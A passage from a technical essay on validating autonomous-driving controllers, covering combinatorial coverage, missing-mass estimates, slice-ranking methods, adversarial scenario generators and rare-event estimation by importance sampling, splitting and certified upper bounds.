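| F | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each factor is "yes" in three of the five tests B to F, and no two factors have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so any two factors are both "yes" in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each factor is also "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in test A.

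Pairwise testing can miss any failure that requires three conditions. Factors 1, 6 and 10 are never all "yes" in the same test. If they stand for darkness, rain and roadworks, a controller that fails only in dark, wet roadworks passes all six tests. The same gap exists for 30 of the 120 possible groups of three. Twelve well-chosen tests would include every combination of settings for any three factors, but they could still miss failures that require four conditions.

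Intermittent failures are also easy to miss. Any two factors are both "yes" in only one or two of the six tests, so if a pair of conditions makes the controller fail 10% of the time, the chance of seeing a failure is between 10% and 19%. A yes/no factor also does not record differences within a condition, such as between shallow and deep water. And if test B fails, the tester has to find out which of its six conditions, or which of the 15 pairs of them, caused the failure.

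*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a driving test set around a covering array for pairs or triples of conditions and adds cases at the boundaries between groups of conditions. It advises testers to respect known orders of difficulty when they group conditions, for example that a slippery road is at least as demanding as one with good grip. This ordering is physically reasonable, but testers shouldn't use it to skip the easier cases, because the end-to-end autopilots tested by Li and colleagues sometimes failed them.

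Testers must decide how many factors to test in combination, but *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a complaint from earlier research that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. Two-way coverage takes little effort, so there is little excuse for skipping it, but a full score is weak evidence of safety.

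### Estimating what remains unseen

A log of real operation can show roughly how much it has missed. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 trips into types by their conditions, and 40 types occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next trip will be of a new type is

types seen once / number of observations = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this probability the *missing mass*. One minus the missing mass is the *sample coverage*, here 96%, which is the same idea as exposure coverage.

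The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips n, estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the types not seen. A type with probability p is absent from all n trips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. This holds for every type, so it holds for their sum. An appendix to *Forking* (2026) gives this derivation and notes that the estimate on average equals the missing mass after n − 1 observations instead of n, which makes no practical difference for 1,000 trips.

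The estimate is fairly rough. If 15 types occurred twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 5.6%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses a search algorithm to find estimators suited to a given sample. Their mean squared error is about a fifth lower than Good–Turing's.

A related formula, the *Good–Toulmin estimate*, predicts how many new types will appear in further trips. With the same counts, it predicts about four in the next 100 trips. The formula works well until the data have doubled but can become unstable beyond that.

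These methods assume the trips are independent draws from the operation the tester cares about. Suppose the tester cuts each trip into ten clips and counts the clips. Every observed type then occurs at least ten times, so none occurs exactly once and the estimated missing mass falls to zero, although the tester has learned nothing new. Trips from the same storm cause a milder form of this error. Labelling mistakes tend to raise the estimate, because a mislabelled trip can look like a new type. The estimate also doesn't apply to deliberately chosen tests, such as a covering array, or to a city where the fleet has never driven.

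The estimate depends just as much on how the tester defines a type. If the tester records the exact minute and place of each trip, every trip is its own type and the estimate is 100%. If the tester records only "day" or "night", the estimate is almost certainly zero.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to conditions seen fewer than τ times. At τ = 5, they calculated that such conditions made up about 95% of operation, both in motion data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. The agreement between the two datasets deserves less weight because the share depends on how finely they divided each one. In another set of motion data, the share rose when they split 14 activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and intensity of movement. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies rather than with the Good–Turing estimate. Observed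 frequencies give every unseen state a probability of zero, so they cannot detect missing mass.

The missing mass also doesn't show how serious the unseen conditions are. The unseen 4% would add 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, twice the entire rate in the running example, if the controller failed in 10% of it, and nothing if the controller handled all of it. Forty types seen once each are compatible with either case. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the harm a failure would do, so that in their example a fall counts five times as much as walking, but nobody can choose a weight for a condition that nobody has thought of.

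Driving researchers have adapted a similar argument, the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, follow a method that Hauer and colleagues proposed in 2019:

1. Sort recorded scenes into categories and calculate how often each occurs.
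2. Add an imaginary category with a small probability, such as 0.001.
3. Simulate random draws until every category has come up, including the imaginary one.
4. Repeat many times, and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

With 15 or 45 fairly common categories, it takes about 3,000 scenes, which is again the clean-record bound of 3 divided by 0.001. Roßberg and colleagues needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128, because finer division creates known categories that are rarer than the imaginary one. Their training set of 9,841 scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128.

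Even a "complete" dataset may lack some categories. The simulation adds only one imaginary category, but there could be many. If 20 unknown categories each had a probability of 0.001, then 3,000 scenes would miss about one of them on average. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their data so that lane changes were about as common as staying in lane, so their category frequencies don't match real traffic. Their numbers illustrate the method but can't be used to calculate how far a fleet should drive.

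### Choosing the next untested slice

Once a tester has a list of untested slices, some of them deserve attention sooner than others. Slice discovery can't rank them because it needs test results. Aich and colleagues propose a scoring rule for this purpose, SliceScorer, for the vision-language models introduced earlier. Their 3,840 slices are 768 combinations of driving conditions, each with five types of question. The rule gives each untested slice the score

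score = rarity weight × neighbour-failure weight

The rarity weight is (1 − E^0.6)², where E is the slice's exposure, estimated as before by multiplying the frequencies of its individual values. A small correction keeps the product from being zero when a value has no examples.

For the neighbour-failure weight, a language model turns the description of each slice into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. The rule finds up to five tested slices that are similar enough to the untested one and multiplies each one's error rate by its similarity, which is at most 1. The weight is 1 plus the largest of these products or 0.8, whichever is smaller. If the model being tested gives wrong answers on 60% of foggy-night questions and a new slice has a similarity of 0.9 to that one, the new slice gets a weight of at least 1.54.

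The rarity weight has very little influence. An average slice has an exposure of 1 in 3,840. A slice ten times as common gets a rarity weight of 0.94, and one ten times as rare gets 1.00, while the neighbour-failure weight ranges from 1 to 1.8. In Aich and colleagues' experiments with lists of 500 slices, leaving out the rarity weight changed the missed risk by less than 1% on the two models for which they report it.

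The independence assumption behind E is clearly wrong, but for the same reason it has little effect on the ranking. A more visible problem is that the rule accepts every combination of values, however implausible. For example, one of its top recommendations for construction zones combines rain with a clear sky.

To test the rule, Aich and colleagues estimated failure rates from a larger, separate collection of data. For each method, they subtracted the average failure rate of the K slices it recommended from that of the K worst slices. The difference, called *regret*, measures missed risk. They report in the abstract that, compared with an adapted version of SliceFinder, SliceScorer reduces regret by 65% on the DriveMM model and by 71% on the Cosmos-Reason2-2B model.

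| Regret (lower is better) | SliceScorer | SliceFinder (adapted) | SliceLine (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMM, K = 500 | 0.349 | 0.319 | 0.288 |
| DriveMM, K = 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| DriveMM, K = 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Cosmos, K = 500 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.392 |
| Cosmos, K = 1,000 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Cosmos, K = 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

The 65% and 71% reductions both come from lists of 5,000, which have room for all 3,840 slices, so the order of the list should hardly matter. SliceFinder's diversity score is the same at 1,000 and 5,000, which suggests that its list stopped early. With lists of 500 or 1,000, where a tester has to choose among slices, SliceScorer missed more risk than either competitor. Aich and colleagues reply that they also want variety, and SliceScorer's recommendations were more varied in lists of 500. That is a fair goal, but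 the two reductions aren't good evidence that the rule finds failures sooner.

The failure rates depend largely on other models' judgements. GPT-4.1 marked the answers by comparing texts, without access to the images. Qwen3-30B labelled the driving conditions, and GPT-5.2 wrote questions and answers for datasets that had none. Four experts checked 100 examples and agreed 83% of the time. However, their reported kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.24, which implies they would have agreed about 77% of the time by chance.

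The experiments also test scene understanding, not control. A model may describe a flooded road correctly and still drive into it, or describe it poorly and stop in time. The tests are open-loop because the model's answers don't change what it sees next. To adapt SliceScorer to a learned controller, a tester could drop the question types, which leaves 768 slices, and replace the judged answers with failure rates from closed-loop runs. Testing near known failures seems sound, but whether similar descriptions lead to similar driving failures is unknown.

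Aich and colleagues also built SliceNav, in which a language model processes a developer's request and selects the steps to run, while SliceScorer does the scoring. When they ran each of 15 requests ten times, the lists of recommended slices overlapped by 96% on average, compared with 3% for a language model that chose slices by itself. This consistency makes the process easier to audit, but the recommendations can still be poor.

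Finding data for a recommended slice can be difficult too. In one run, SliceNav identified 225 of the 240 foggy-highway slices as untested and searched for matching images. The images it retrieved covered only two kinds of scene, both in dry daytime conditions away from intersections. A tester should therefore check what the new data contain before marking a slice as covered.

### Neuron coverage

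Some testers look inside the neural network instead of at driving conditions. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may contain an undetected fault.

The evidence that neuron coverage predicts failures is weak, and most of it is about image classifiers rather than controllers. A larger test set usually has both higher coverage and more failures, so a fair comparison has to use test sets of the same size.

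Full neuron coverage can also be very easy to reach. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each responds to a random 5% of ordinary dry-road images. After 200 such images, there is a 97% chance that every neuron has responded at least once, even though the test has included no wet roads. A controller that treats wet and dry roads alike may also have no neurons that respond only to wet roads. Neuron coverage is therefore least informative about the conditions that were most neglected in training. An input that activates an unusual group of neurons may still be worth examining, but the coverage percentage shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

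### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an ODD, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Developers can add their own attributes. ISO 34504 provides matching tags for scenarios. Together they give testers a shared vocabulary, but a list of conditions doesn't determine how many runs each one needs.

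ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Neurohr (2023) explains in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* that the standard defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. Developers are expected to look for *triggering conditions*, which set off the hazardous behaviour, and to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about, so checking a fixed list of conditions is not enough.

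De Gelder and colleagues describe a safety assessment framework for vehicle approval, proposed by a United Nations working party in 2021, that requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain (ODD) adequately. As of 2024, they considered the adequate coverage score an open question and expected it to depend on the tags and the number of examples required for each. A regulator would probably learn more from the list of tags and the number of runs per slice than from a single percentage.

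### Conditions outside the taxonomy

A *taxonomy* is the list of factors and values that a tester uses to describe conditions. Testing every combination in a taxonomy gives no evidence about the factors it leaves out. Suppose the ten yes/no factors don't include flooding, and a tester runs all 1,024 combinations on roads without floods. Coverage is 100%, but adding flooding as an eleventh factor raises the number of combinations to 2,048, and the same tests then cover 50%.

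The Good–Turing estimate also misses conditions that the log has no label for. If there is no label for floods, flooded trips are recorded as "wet road" and never count as new, so the true share of unfamiliar conditions may be well above 4%.

No list of conditions can be final. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible and calls instead for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Adee points out in a thesis on automated driving that the world also changes after the design is finished. De Gelder and colleagues add that a car has to cope with the conditions it encounters, which may differ from the written operational design domain, and they leave measuring that difference to future research.

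A language model can suggest additions to the taxonomy. SliceNav can add values such as "dusk" or "tunnel", which expands the space to more than 91 million combinations. In this larger space, SliceScorer hardly did better than random choice. With lists of 5,000, its regret was 0.1827 on DriveMM, compared with 0.1830 for random lists, and 0.1507 on Cosmos, compared with 0.1511. Any list of suggestions is also limited to conditions that a person or model can name in advance.

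Unexplained results are a better source of new conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts with a statistical model of how known conditions affect a sensor. A significance test picks out scenes that help reveal what the model lacks, and experts examine them for possible triggering conditions. The researchers add these to the model and test it again. They tried the significance test on real LiDAR data. The method can reveal conditions that nobody had listed, but only if they occur in the data and have a visible effect.

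A tester can also have people review a random sample of trips and write down anything the taxonomy does not include. If they review 300 independent trips and find nothing outside the taxonomy, the clean-record bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of trips contain something they would have noticed. The bound does not cover conditions that the reviewers would overlook, and a condition that occurs once in 100,000 trips will almost certainly not be in the sample.

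## How can simulation find and measure failures too rare to observe?

In a simulator, a tester can create a condition that no log contains and repeat it thousands of times without hurting anyone. Testers can use simulation to find failures or to estimate how often they occur, but success at finding them is little evidence that the estimate is good. Testers searching for a failure can concentrate on dangerous conditions as heavily as they like, because a single reproducible crash is enough. To estimate the failure rate, they also have to account for how often ordinary operation leads to that crash.

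Suppose a search program steers a nearby vehicle and makes the tested car crash in 40% of its runs. How often such manoeuvres cause crashes in ordinary traffic also depends on how often they occur there. If they occur on one trip in 1,000, they cause four crashes per 10,000 trips, but if they occur on one trip in 10 million, they cause four per 100 million.

### Searching for failures

If a controller fails once in 10,000 runs, random search needs 10,000 runs on average to find the first failure. Most other search methods are faster because they learn from runs that almost failed.

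*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. At each time step, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading. It tries to maximise

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t in ordinary operation. The program is usually a reinforcement learner, which receives a large penalty if the run ends safely and a smaller one if it was close. For example, a car might hit a pedestrian after one sensor error of three standard deviations or after six successive errors of one standard deviation. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the second sequence is about 4.5 times as likely, so adaptive stress testing prefers it.

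The most likely failure is a sensible one to fix first, but a search for it may settle on a single kind of failure and leave the others unexplored, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. A thousand less likely failures may also matter more together than the most likely one.

A well-trained controller fails too rarely to guide a search for its failures, but earlier versions of it failed more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) trains a predictor on those earlier failures and uses it to choose the starting conditions for testing the final controller. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method relies on the final controller sharing weaknesses with its earlier versions, so it gives little help with weaknesses that appeared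 late in training.

ADV-0, the training method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, trains controllers against a *learned adversary*, which works as follows:

1. A model trained on recorded traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle.
2. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with the tested car's recent paths and estimates the return J that the car would get.
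3. The program picks path k with a probability proportional to exp(−J_k/τ). A small τ nearly always selects the worst path for the car, while a large τ makes the choice almost random.
4. The model is adjusted to propose more paths like those that gave the car a low return.

Because the adversary targets the return and not just collisions, it also finds failures where the car stalls at an intersection or leaves its route. The quick calculation in step 2 ignores how the car would react, but its rankings of pairs of paths agreed with full simulations 80% of the time.

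*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of a search that only rewards bad outcomes. The search may exploit a loophole in the simulator, keep producing one easy kind of crash, or give the same score to crashes with different causes, such as recognising a vehicle too late and unstable steering. SPHINX therefore examines the controller before designing new scenarios, recording which parts of the image influenced each decision, how uncertain the decision was and how abruptly the controls changed. A vision-language model turns this evidence into a diagnosis, and a language model modifies the scenario to match. This is a reasonable way to choose the next test, but the diagnosis is a hypothesis. Failures in the new scenarios would reveal a weakness in the controller whether or not the diagnosis was right.

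### What an adversarial success rate measures

The experiments with ADV-0 show how much a crash rate depends on who designs the attacks. They test the same controllers against several published scenario generators, all starting from recorded traffic:

| Scenarios | Learned controller crashes | Rule-based controller crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, unchanged | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| GOOSE | 13.9% | 24.5% |
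| KING | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| SAGE | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| SEAL | 37.6% | 36.7% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Heuristic attack | 69.6% | 74.7% |

The learned controller's crash rate ranges from 13.9% to 69.6%, so none of these figures can be its failure rate on the road. It crashes even less often in GOOSE's scenarios than in the unchanged recordings. The choice of generator can also change which controller looks better, since the learned one crashes less often in seven rows but more often under AdvTrajOpt and SEAL.

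Testing each controller against several generators, as this 2026 paper does, is therefore much better than testing it against one. It can also show whether adversarial training has only taught a controller to cope with the adversary it trained against. Controllers trained with ADV-0 crashed less often than the others in all five test environments, including those built by other generators. Averaged over six learning algorithms, they crashed in 27.1% of CAT's scenarios, while controllers trained against CAT crashed in 31.3%. Still, results that agree across generators apply only to the conditions the generators vary. Generators that control only other vehicles, for example, don't test how a controller handles a flooded road.

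Plausibility is a separate question. An unconstrained adversary would soon learn to drive other cars straight at the tested one. ADV-0 keeps its adversary close to the model of recorded traffic, and its theoretical best adversary would choose a path with a probability proportional to

probability in ordinary traffic × exp(−J/τ)

This excludes manoeuvres to which the traffic model assigns almost no probability, but those that remain can still be rare. The chosen paths were less likely under the traffic model than CAT's, as expected in a search for rare events.

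A plausible crash may also be unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it cannot brake in time to avoid a stationary obstacle that appears 10 metres ahead. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, note that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the policy does. They count dangerous events without assigning blame, which makes sense for estimating total risk but not for finding faults to fix.

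If a baseline controller, or a planner that knows the future, gets safely through a scenario where the tested controller crashed, the crash was avoidable. This doesn't show that the baseline is better overall. For example, if two controllers each fail in a different 10% of scenarios, an adversary trained against the first will select scenarios where the second usually succeeds.

### What plain sampling costs

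For an estimate, the simplest method is to draw conditions at their ordinary frequencies, run the simulator N times and count the failures. This is *plain Monte Carlo* sampling. If the failure probability is p, the estimated rate has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its relative error ε, the standard error divided by p, is

ε = √((1 − p)/(pN)), so N = (1 − p)/(pε²) ≈ 1/(pε²)

For p = 0.0001 and a relative error of 10%, N is about a million, because the tester needs about 100 failures and each takes 10,000 runs on average. A relative standard error of 10% is nearly the same as the precision of 20% at 95% confidence used earlier for road mileage. In an example from Corso and colleagues, the failure probability is one in a billion, and a 10% error requires 100 billion runs.

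### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary operation and Q(x) its probability in the test. The failure probability is a sum over the conditions that lead to failure, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

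The tester can therefore draw N conditions from Q and estimate p by

p̂ = (1/N) × sum of w(x) over the runs that fail, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

Suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly in 0.1% of ordinary runs, and that the controller fails in 10% of those runs and in no others. The failure probability p is then 0.0001. If the tester makes sudden braking occur in half of all test runs, each failure must be weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra braking. About 5% of test runs fail, so the weighted estimate of p is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, as it should be. The variance of one weighted run is 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001², or 19 times p², so estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes 1,900 runs, compared with about a million ordinary runs.

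Testers make the same correction when they oversample a rare slice, but here it applies to single conditions. It works as long as Q gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure. The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every run would then have weight p, so one run would give p exactly. But constructing the ideal Q requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate this Q instead.

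If a run has many steps, the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

w = P(x₁)/Q(x₁) × P(x₂)/Q(x₂) × … × P(x_T)/Q(x_T)

Corso and colleagues use the fact that the simulator's dynamics cancel out of this product, so the tester only needs to know the disturbance probabilities. However, small changes compound over many steps. If Q shifts a normally distributed error by half a standard deviation at each of 40 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 22,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate, and most tests won't include any of them.

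### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* learns Q in stages. It needs a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during the run, so that it can learn from runs that did not fail:

1. Run a batch of simulations, starting with the ordinary distribution P.
2. Rank the runs by danger and treat the worst share ρ as failures for now. O'Kelly and colleagues usually choose ρ between 1% and 20%.
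3. Fit a new Q to those runs, giving each the weight P/Q. Within a chosen family of distributions, this means finding the one that maximises the sum of w(x) × log Q(x) over the selected runs.
4. Repeat with the new Q until the worst share consists of real failures.
5. Draw new runs from the final Q and estimate p by importance sampling.

The name comes from step 3, which minimises the cross-entropy between the ideal Q and the fitted one.

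For example, suppose the danger of a run is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller fails when the danger exceeds 3.72, which has a probability of 0.0001. With ρ = 10%, the first stage selects the runs above 1.28, whose average is about 1.8. The second stage draws runs around 1.8 and moves the centre to about 3.3, and the third moves it to about 4.0. About 60% of runs drawn around 4.0 fail, and about 420 final runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

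O'Kelly and colleagues simulated the tested car and five other vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled the other five. The cross-entropy method adjusted about 500 variables, including speeds, positions and some of the networks' weights. It learned to box the tested car in and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

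The acceleration of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling reported in the paper's abstract refers, in the experiments, to the number of dangerous events sampled. The variance of the estimate, which determines how many runs are needed, fell by a factor of 2 to 16 for a controller without camera images. Learning Q for this controller also took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the final estimate. At the rarest threshold, plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have been about twice as precise. The result was better for a camera-based controller, because learning its Q took only 20,000 runs. The method therefore saves runs only if learning Q takes few of them or the tester can reuse Q, for example on the next version of the controller.

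### Adaptive splitting

*Adaptive splitting* leaves the probabilities alone and restarts promising runs. A run that has come close to failing is more likely to fail than a new one, so the method copies it up to the dangerous moment and simulates several continuations. The failure probability becomes a product of larger ones:

p = P(danger passes level 1) × P(passes level 2 | passed level 1) × … × P(fails | passed the last level)

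Four levels with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.0001. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use smaller steps:

1. Simulate N = 250 complete runs and calculate how close each came to breaking a traffic rule.
2. Discard the K = 25 safest runs and set the next level just beyond them.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a random survivor up to the moment when it passed the new level, and simulate the rest again with new random disturbances.
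4. Repeat until the level reaches an actual violation. After M stages, the estimate is ((N − K)/N)^M times the share of final runs that break the rule.

Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so estimating a probability of 0.0001 takes about 87 stages. This requires 250 complete runs and roughly 2,200 partial ones. If the copies quickly became independent of their originals, the relative error would be about 20%. Plain sampling needs 250,000 runs to reach the same error.

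Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a car that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle. Its planner was an optimisation program, not a learned policy, but it relied on a learned LiDAR detector, whose simulated errors were the only source of randomness. They averaged five repetitions of each method:

| Traffic rule | Reference value from 100,000 plain runs | Plain sampling, 250 runs | Cross-entropy method | Splitting |
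|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 0.0000071 | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Don't pass traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

The cross-entropy method performed very poorly. For the third rule, its sampling distribution Q produced more violations as learning went on, but the estimated probability of a violation kept falling, apparently because Q had learned to produce a small set of very unlikely violations. A high failure rate under Q therefore doesn't mean that the estimate is good.

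Splitting came close to the reference value on three rules. On the rarest rule it was about seven times too high, although the reference value there rests on only about five violations. Its estimates also varied a lot between repetitions, with a reported spread of 0.0021 around an average of 0.0015 for the braking rule. By the formula above, splitting uses about 1,500 partial runs beyond the first 250 for that rule. Plain sampling with 1,750 complete runs would have a standard error of about 0.0011, but the table compares splitting with only 250 plain runs, which makes splitting look better than it was. Splitting should help more when failures are rarer, provided that the danger measure really guides runs towards them. With a poor choice of K, all remaining runs sometimes ended up with the same danger score, which left no runs to copy.

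### How much faster is accelerated testing?

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues reported a much larger speedup, with testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained simulated vehicles to challenge an automated car and removed the uneventful steps from the training data, so the vehicles learned only from critical moments. This applies Liu and Feng's argument about ordinary samples. The trained vehicles drove normally most of the time and adversarially at selected moments, which kept the weights manageable. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on a track, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

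Acceleration factors depend heavily on how rare the failures are. In the simple normal example, importance sampling needs 420 runs where plain sampling needs a million, a factor of about 2,400. If the failure probability is one in a million instead, importance sampling needs about 540 runs and plain sampling 100 million, a factor of 185,000. The factor grows because plain sampling needs 100 times as many runs, while the same importance sampling method needs slightly more than before. An acceleration factor should therefore always be reported with the failure probability, the precision reached and the number of runs spent on learning.

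The unit of cost matters too. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an adversary that changes its behaviour at every step. Their method aims for

new probability of a disturbance = ordinary probability × (chance of failure after it) / (chance of failure before it)

If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 now and would be 1 in 100 after the vehicle ahead brakes, the method makes braking ten times as likely at that moment. It has to learn these chances as it runs. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, it needed 552 episodes, while plain sampling needed 19,306. It used 35 times fewer episodes but only nine times fewer time steps, because its episodes were longer on average.

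In 2026, work on searching for failures is more active than work on estimating their probability. ADV-0 and SPHINX use generated scenarios to expose weaknesses and retrain the controller, and the crash rates reported for ADV-0 are the raw rates within those scenarios. ADV-0's adversary reweights ordinary traffic to choose attacks, not to calculate how often they would happen. Combining search with estimation would require the probability of each attack in ordinary traffic, and traffic models are least reliable for those manoeuvres.

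### A missed failure mode

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose a controller has two separate *failure modes*, one when a car cuts in from the left during braking and the other when a cyclist appears from behind a van. Each has a probability of 0.00005, so p is 0.0001. Suppose also that the sampler finds only the first mode and produces it in half of its runs, with a weight of 0.0001 each. After 1,000 runs, the estimate is about 0.00005, with a standard error of 3% and a 95% interval of 0.000047 to 0.000053. The true value is twice the estimate and about 30 standard errors away.

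The estimate is still correct on average, as long as Q gives the second mode some probability. Suppose the mode occurs once in 10 million test runs. Its weight is then 0.00005 × 10,000,000, or 500. Out of 10,000 tests with 1,000 runs each, about 9,999 would miss the mode and give half the true failure rate. The remaining one would give a rate of about 50%. The average over all the tests is right, but a tester who does only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is half the true rate.

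*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the standard error can stay small in such cases and shows this on a mathematical example with two modes. A cross-entropy method that used a single bell-shaped distribution found only one of the modes. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method with two bell-shaped distributions did well, but a tester would have to know or guess that one was not enough.

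This makes the motorway results look slightly suspicious. O'Kelly and colleagues published eight pairs of estimates, and the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the plain one in seven of them, in two cases by about 2.5 standard errors. Their Q also had a single peak in each variable, which makes it hard to cover two separate modes. The eight comparisons aren't independent, because each controller's runs count towards several thresholds, so the pattern could still be due to chance.

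There are several partial remedies. *Multiple importance sampling* draws from several distributions, each of which can cover a different mode, and calculates the weights from their average. *Defensive importance sampling* includes P itself in the mixture. If 10% of runs come from P, no weight can exceed 10. But only 1,000 of 10,000 runs would then come from P, and there is a 5% chance that any of those would show the second mode.

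Checking the estimate with plain sampling also takes a lot of computation. In 100,000 plain runs, the tester would expect ten failures if the true rate is 0.0001 and five if it is 0.00005, and those counts are hard to tell apart. A check that takes less computation is to calculate the weights P/Q of failures found by an independent search. A very large weight means that the sampler would almost never have produced that failure. This is probably the best use of a failure search in an estimate, although it can only reveal failure modes that the search has found.

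### Upper bounds on the failure probability

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead, which counts every untested region as a failure unless there is a reason not to. The reason comes from an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*: if the controller fails under some conditions, it also fails under any that are at least as extreme in every variable. It follows that a success clears all milder conditions. For example, if the car stops in time in 8 mm of rain per hour at 60 km/h, it would also stop in less rain at a lower speed. The method has four steps:

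1. Run a first set of tests, preferably with many failures and near misses, and label each run as safe or failed.
2. Mark every condition that is milder than some safe run in all variables. Under the assumption, none of these can fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failed runs, and tighten its threshold until its safe region lies entirely inside the marked one. Everything outside counts as a failure.
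4. Find the most likely points of the remaining region with an exact optimisation method, centre one sampling distribution on each, and estimate the region's total probability by importance sampling.

Step 4 can find all of these points because the network gives the region a known shape, which is impossible for the unknown set of real failures. A mode that the first tests missed still lies in the region, so the bound includes it. The result can be too high and still has ordinary sampling error, but a missed mode shouldn't make it too low.

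In the example with two modes, the bounds always held, even though the first tests came from the poor cross-entropy sampler. The neural network kept the region simple. Without it, the region had a jagged edge with 64 likely points instead of 2, and the bound was up to 100 times higher.

All four end-to-end autopilots that Li and colleagues tested failed some cases that were easier than cases they had passed, which violates the method's assumption of orthogonal monotonicity. The assumption seems more plausible for physical limits, such as braking distance on ice, than for a neural network's decisions. A single failure under milder conditions would invalidate the certificate, and nothing in the method directs the search toward those conditions.

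The bound is also likely to become looser as the number of variables grows. Suppose the variables are independent and a safe run is at the median of each. The run rules out failure in a quarter of ordinary conditions if there are two variables, but in only about one in a million if there are 20.

### Errors in the simulator and in the assumed traffic

The methods above estimate the probability of failure in simulation. More runs make that estimate more precise, but they don't correct for differences between the simulator and real roads.

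The estimated probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to the assumed distribution P. In the normal example, the controller fails when the danger exceeds 3.72 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, that threshold is only 3.38 true standard deviations from the mean, and the failure probability is 0.00036 instead of 0.0001. Measuring the simulated probability to within 10% is of little use if a small error in P makes the true probability 3.6 times larger. A tester should at least repeat the calculation with several plausible versions of P. With importance sampling, this takes little extra computation because the old runs need only new weights, provided that Q still covers the failures well.

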